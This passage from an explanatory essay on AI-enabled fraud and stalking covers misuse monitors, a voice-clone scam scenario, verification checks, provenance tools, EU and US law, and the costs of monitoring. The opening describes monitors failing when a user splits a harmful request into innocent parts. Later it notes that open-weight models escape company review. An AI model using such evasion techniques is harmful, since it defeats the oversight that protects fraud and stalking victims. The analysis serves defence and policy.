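To prevent harm without blocking ordinary users, a company needs to step in at the point where a conversation becomes harmful. Current monitors are not good at finding that point. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on about 6,200 constructed conversation transcripts, and all the monitors did poorly when the user had split a harmful request into innocent parts.

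Even a perfect monitor could not reliably tell the stranger from a reporter or a man looking for his lost brother. A company could give vetted journalists fuller access, but it would then be deciding who counts as a journalist, and its records would show what each of them was investigating. A less drastic rule would withhold only private phone numbers and home addresses. This would protect Ana's father and barely affect most reporting, but it would hinder the man looking for his brother.

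If the company closes the stranger's account, he can switch to an open-weight model, which he can download and run on his own computer, where nobody reviews his requests. He would still need to fetch web pages, so limits set by search engines and websites would apply whichever model he used. Safeguards at AI companies are still worth having because many people who cause harm are lazy or in a hurry, but these safeguards are weakest against someone willing to spend a weekend setting up a computer.

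### Checking before paying

Without knowing anything about AI, the father could have stopped the fraud by hanging up and calling Ana on the number he already had. The story about the lost bag made this seem pointless, since her phone might have been in it, but the real Ana would probably have answered.

A call-back does not depend on how good the clone is or how well the father judges voices. If the caller really is Ana, it only delays her by a minute.

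An agreed password also works when Ana has no phone. The FBI advised families in December 2024 to choose a secret word or phrase for this purpose. It should not be a fact about the family, such as a pet's name, because an AI agent might find that online. A question about a shared memory can also work. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that someone imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive had called one of the company's executives. The caller hung up when asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended.

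Companies can require a second person to approve large payments. At Arup, an approver who joined the faked video meeting might have been fooled too. The second person therefore has to confirm the request using contact details that did not come from the caller.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account. If the father had entered Ana's name, he would have seen a warning, although the stranger could have told him to pay "a friend" instead. UK banks have generally had to refund victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000 since October 2024, which gives the banks a financial reason to ask more questions.

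The evidence for all these checks consists mostly of individual cases, and a trial like the consenting-family experiment described in the previous section could measure how often people use them under pressure. The invented figures from Ana's threat model can at least show how the checks compare with safeguards at AI companies. The stranger had 40 hours, needed 30 minutes per family and succeeded with 5% of them:

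| What changes | Families reached | Success rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 5% | €8,000 |
| AI safeguards slow him to two hours per family | 20 | 5% | €2,000 |
| Half of families always call back | 80 | 2.5% | €4,000 |
| Both | 20 | 2.5% | €1,000 |

Slowing the stranger down looks better in this table, but the benefit disappears if he switches to an open-weight model that is just as fast. The families' checks would still halve the amount he takes in that case.

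Such checks protect decisions, so they work only if the harm depends on a decision. They cannot help a woman when a stranger alters her photograph or a former partner works out her new address.

### What provenance can and cannot show

Provenance is information about where a picture, a recording or a message came from. A related tool, proof of personhood, shows that a human being is behind an account. *Clear Human Web* (2026) compares several of these proofs, which make up the last three rows of the table.

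| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark, a hidden signal that an AI system adds to its output | That a particular system probably made the content | That unmarked content is real |
| Signed media, a file with a cryptographic record of its origin | Who signed the file and whether it has changed since | That the scene was genuine, or that unsigned files are fake |
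| Device attestation, in which a manufacturer vouches for a phone | That a request came from a genuine device | That a person was using it |
| Iris scan | That a unique human enrolled | That the person is honest |
| Personhood credential, of which an issuer gives each person only one | That the holder is a unique person to that issuer | The same; nobody has yet deployed one |

None of these would have saved the father's €2,000. An ordinary phone call has no file for him to inspect, and the stranger would pass any proof of personhood because he is a real person with a genuine phone.

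Personhood checks are more useful against invented citizens. If a public agency accepted one comment per credential, someone who wanted to send 20,000 fake comments would need 20,000 people to cooperate. Some people would sell their credentials, but the price would limit how many fake comments got through.

The best-known working system is World ID, which scans people's irises with a device called an Orb to check that nobody enrols twice. People can then prove that they are enrolled without saying who they are, using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that reveals nothing beyond the fact being proved. The weak point is the organisation that does the scanning. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the company behind World ID to stop collecting data in Spain. *BioBind* (2026) reports that one of World's draft designs for checking a returning user would send raw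 biometric data to a sealed-off part of a cloud server, although the existing face check runs on the user's phone.

Provenance can also conflict with privacy. A website that strips all hidden data from photographs keeps people from revealing where they live, but may delete the signature that shows a picture is authentic. Site operators would need to remove the location and keep the signature, which is harder than deleting everything.

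European law now requires some provenance information. Labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content became compulsory on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), though providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. These rules will help people who want to be honest about their use of AI and platforms that want to sort what users upload, but a fraudster who runs a downloaded voice model will not label his calls.

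### Laws that do not need a breach

Computer-misuse law mostly doesn't cover opening public pages, but several other laws do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires anyone who collects information about people to have a legal basis, even if the information is public.

The strongest precedent is *Google Spain* (2014), the ruling on the old newspaper notice about a man's debt. It lets people ask a search engine to remove certain results for searches on their name. The court reasoned that such a search produces a structured overview of someone's life, and that connecting the information without the search engine would have been impossible or very difficult. This reasoning applies even better to an AI agent that writes a dossier.

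The right has limits. The public's interest can outweigh it, especially when the person has a role in public life. An agent may also find a delisted page by searching for a town and a profession instead of a name. The regulation also exempts purely personal activities, and a man who compiles a profile of his former partner might try to rely on that exemption.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to build or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of photographs from the internet or security cameras. The ban does not cover someone who collects pictures of one woman, because that collection is targeted. The Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that flattered a lonely man into a ruinous investment might break this rule. A political chatbot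 that gave true but selective facts probably would not, because both the deception and the harm would be hard to prove.

The AI Act's newest prohibition, on "nudification", has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (text quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). It also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

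Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers can't put AI systems on the EU market without adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, against the banned material. This makes the developer responsible before anyone is hurt, as was needed when altered photographs flooded X. But many users there asked Grok to put a woman in a bikini, and such a picture may not count as showing "intimate parts". The ban covers audio only if it is intimate or sexual, so it would not have required the cloning service to ask for Ana's consent.

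The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A victim can request removal without identifying who made the image, but she must first discover that it exists, and thousands of people may see it before it comes down.

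### What the defences cost

Identity checks can create a familiar security risk, the theft of identity documents. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers who had compromised an outside contractor might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some of those users had submitted them to prove their age. Requiring every commenter to show a passport would discourage fake accounts, but it would also expose more passports to theft and drive away whistleblowers and abuse survivors. Proofs that reveal only that someone is a person would do less damage, if people trusted the issuer.

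Rules about content can remove lawful speech. A platform that has 48 hours to judge a complaint, and faces penalties only for leaving an image up, will sometimes delete lawful material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned before the Take It Down Act passed that people could abuse its removal process. The deadline is still reasonable for intimate images, because each day online can do lasting harm and a wrongly deleted picture can usually be restored. It would be much harder to defend for an unflattering news article, which is one reason *Google Spain* requires balancing competing interests.

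Monitoring burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose an AI company has ten million users, 1,000 of whom are planning a fraud, and its monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 fraudsters and about 100,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of flagged users would be innocent. Someone would have to read their conversations, which may include questions about an illness or a divorce, and the company would have to store those conversations for longer.

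Some of the innocent people would be the ones these defences are meant to protect. A woman who has left a violent partner may want to know whether he has moved closer, where he works now and when he is away, and her requests would look very much like a stalker's. A company could reduce such mistakes by reviewing only accounts that collect phone numbers or addresses for many unrelated people. It would then have a good chance of noticing the man who researched 80 families, but would almost certainly miss a stalker with a single target.
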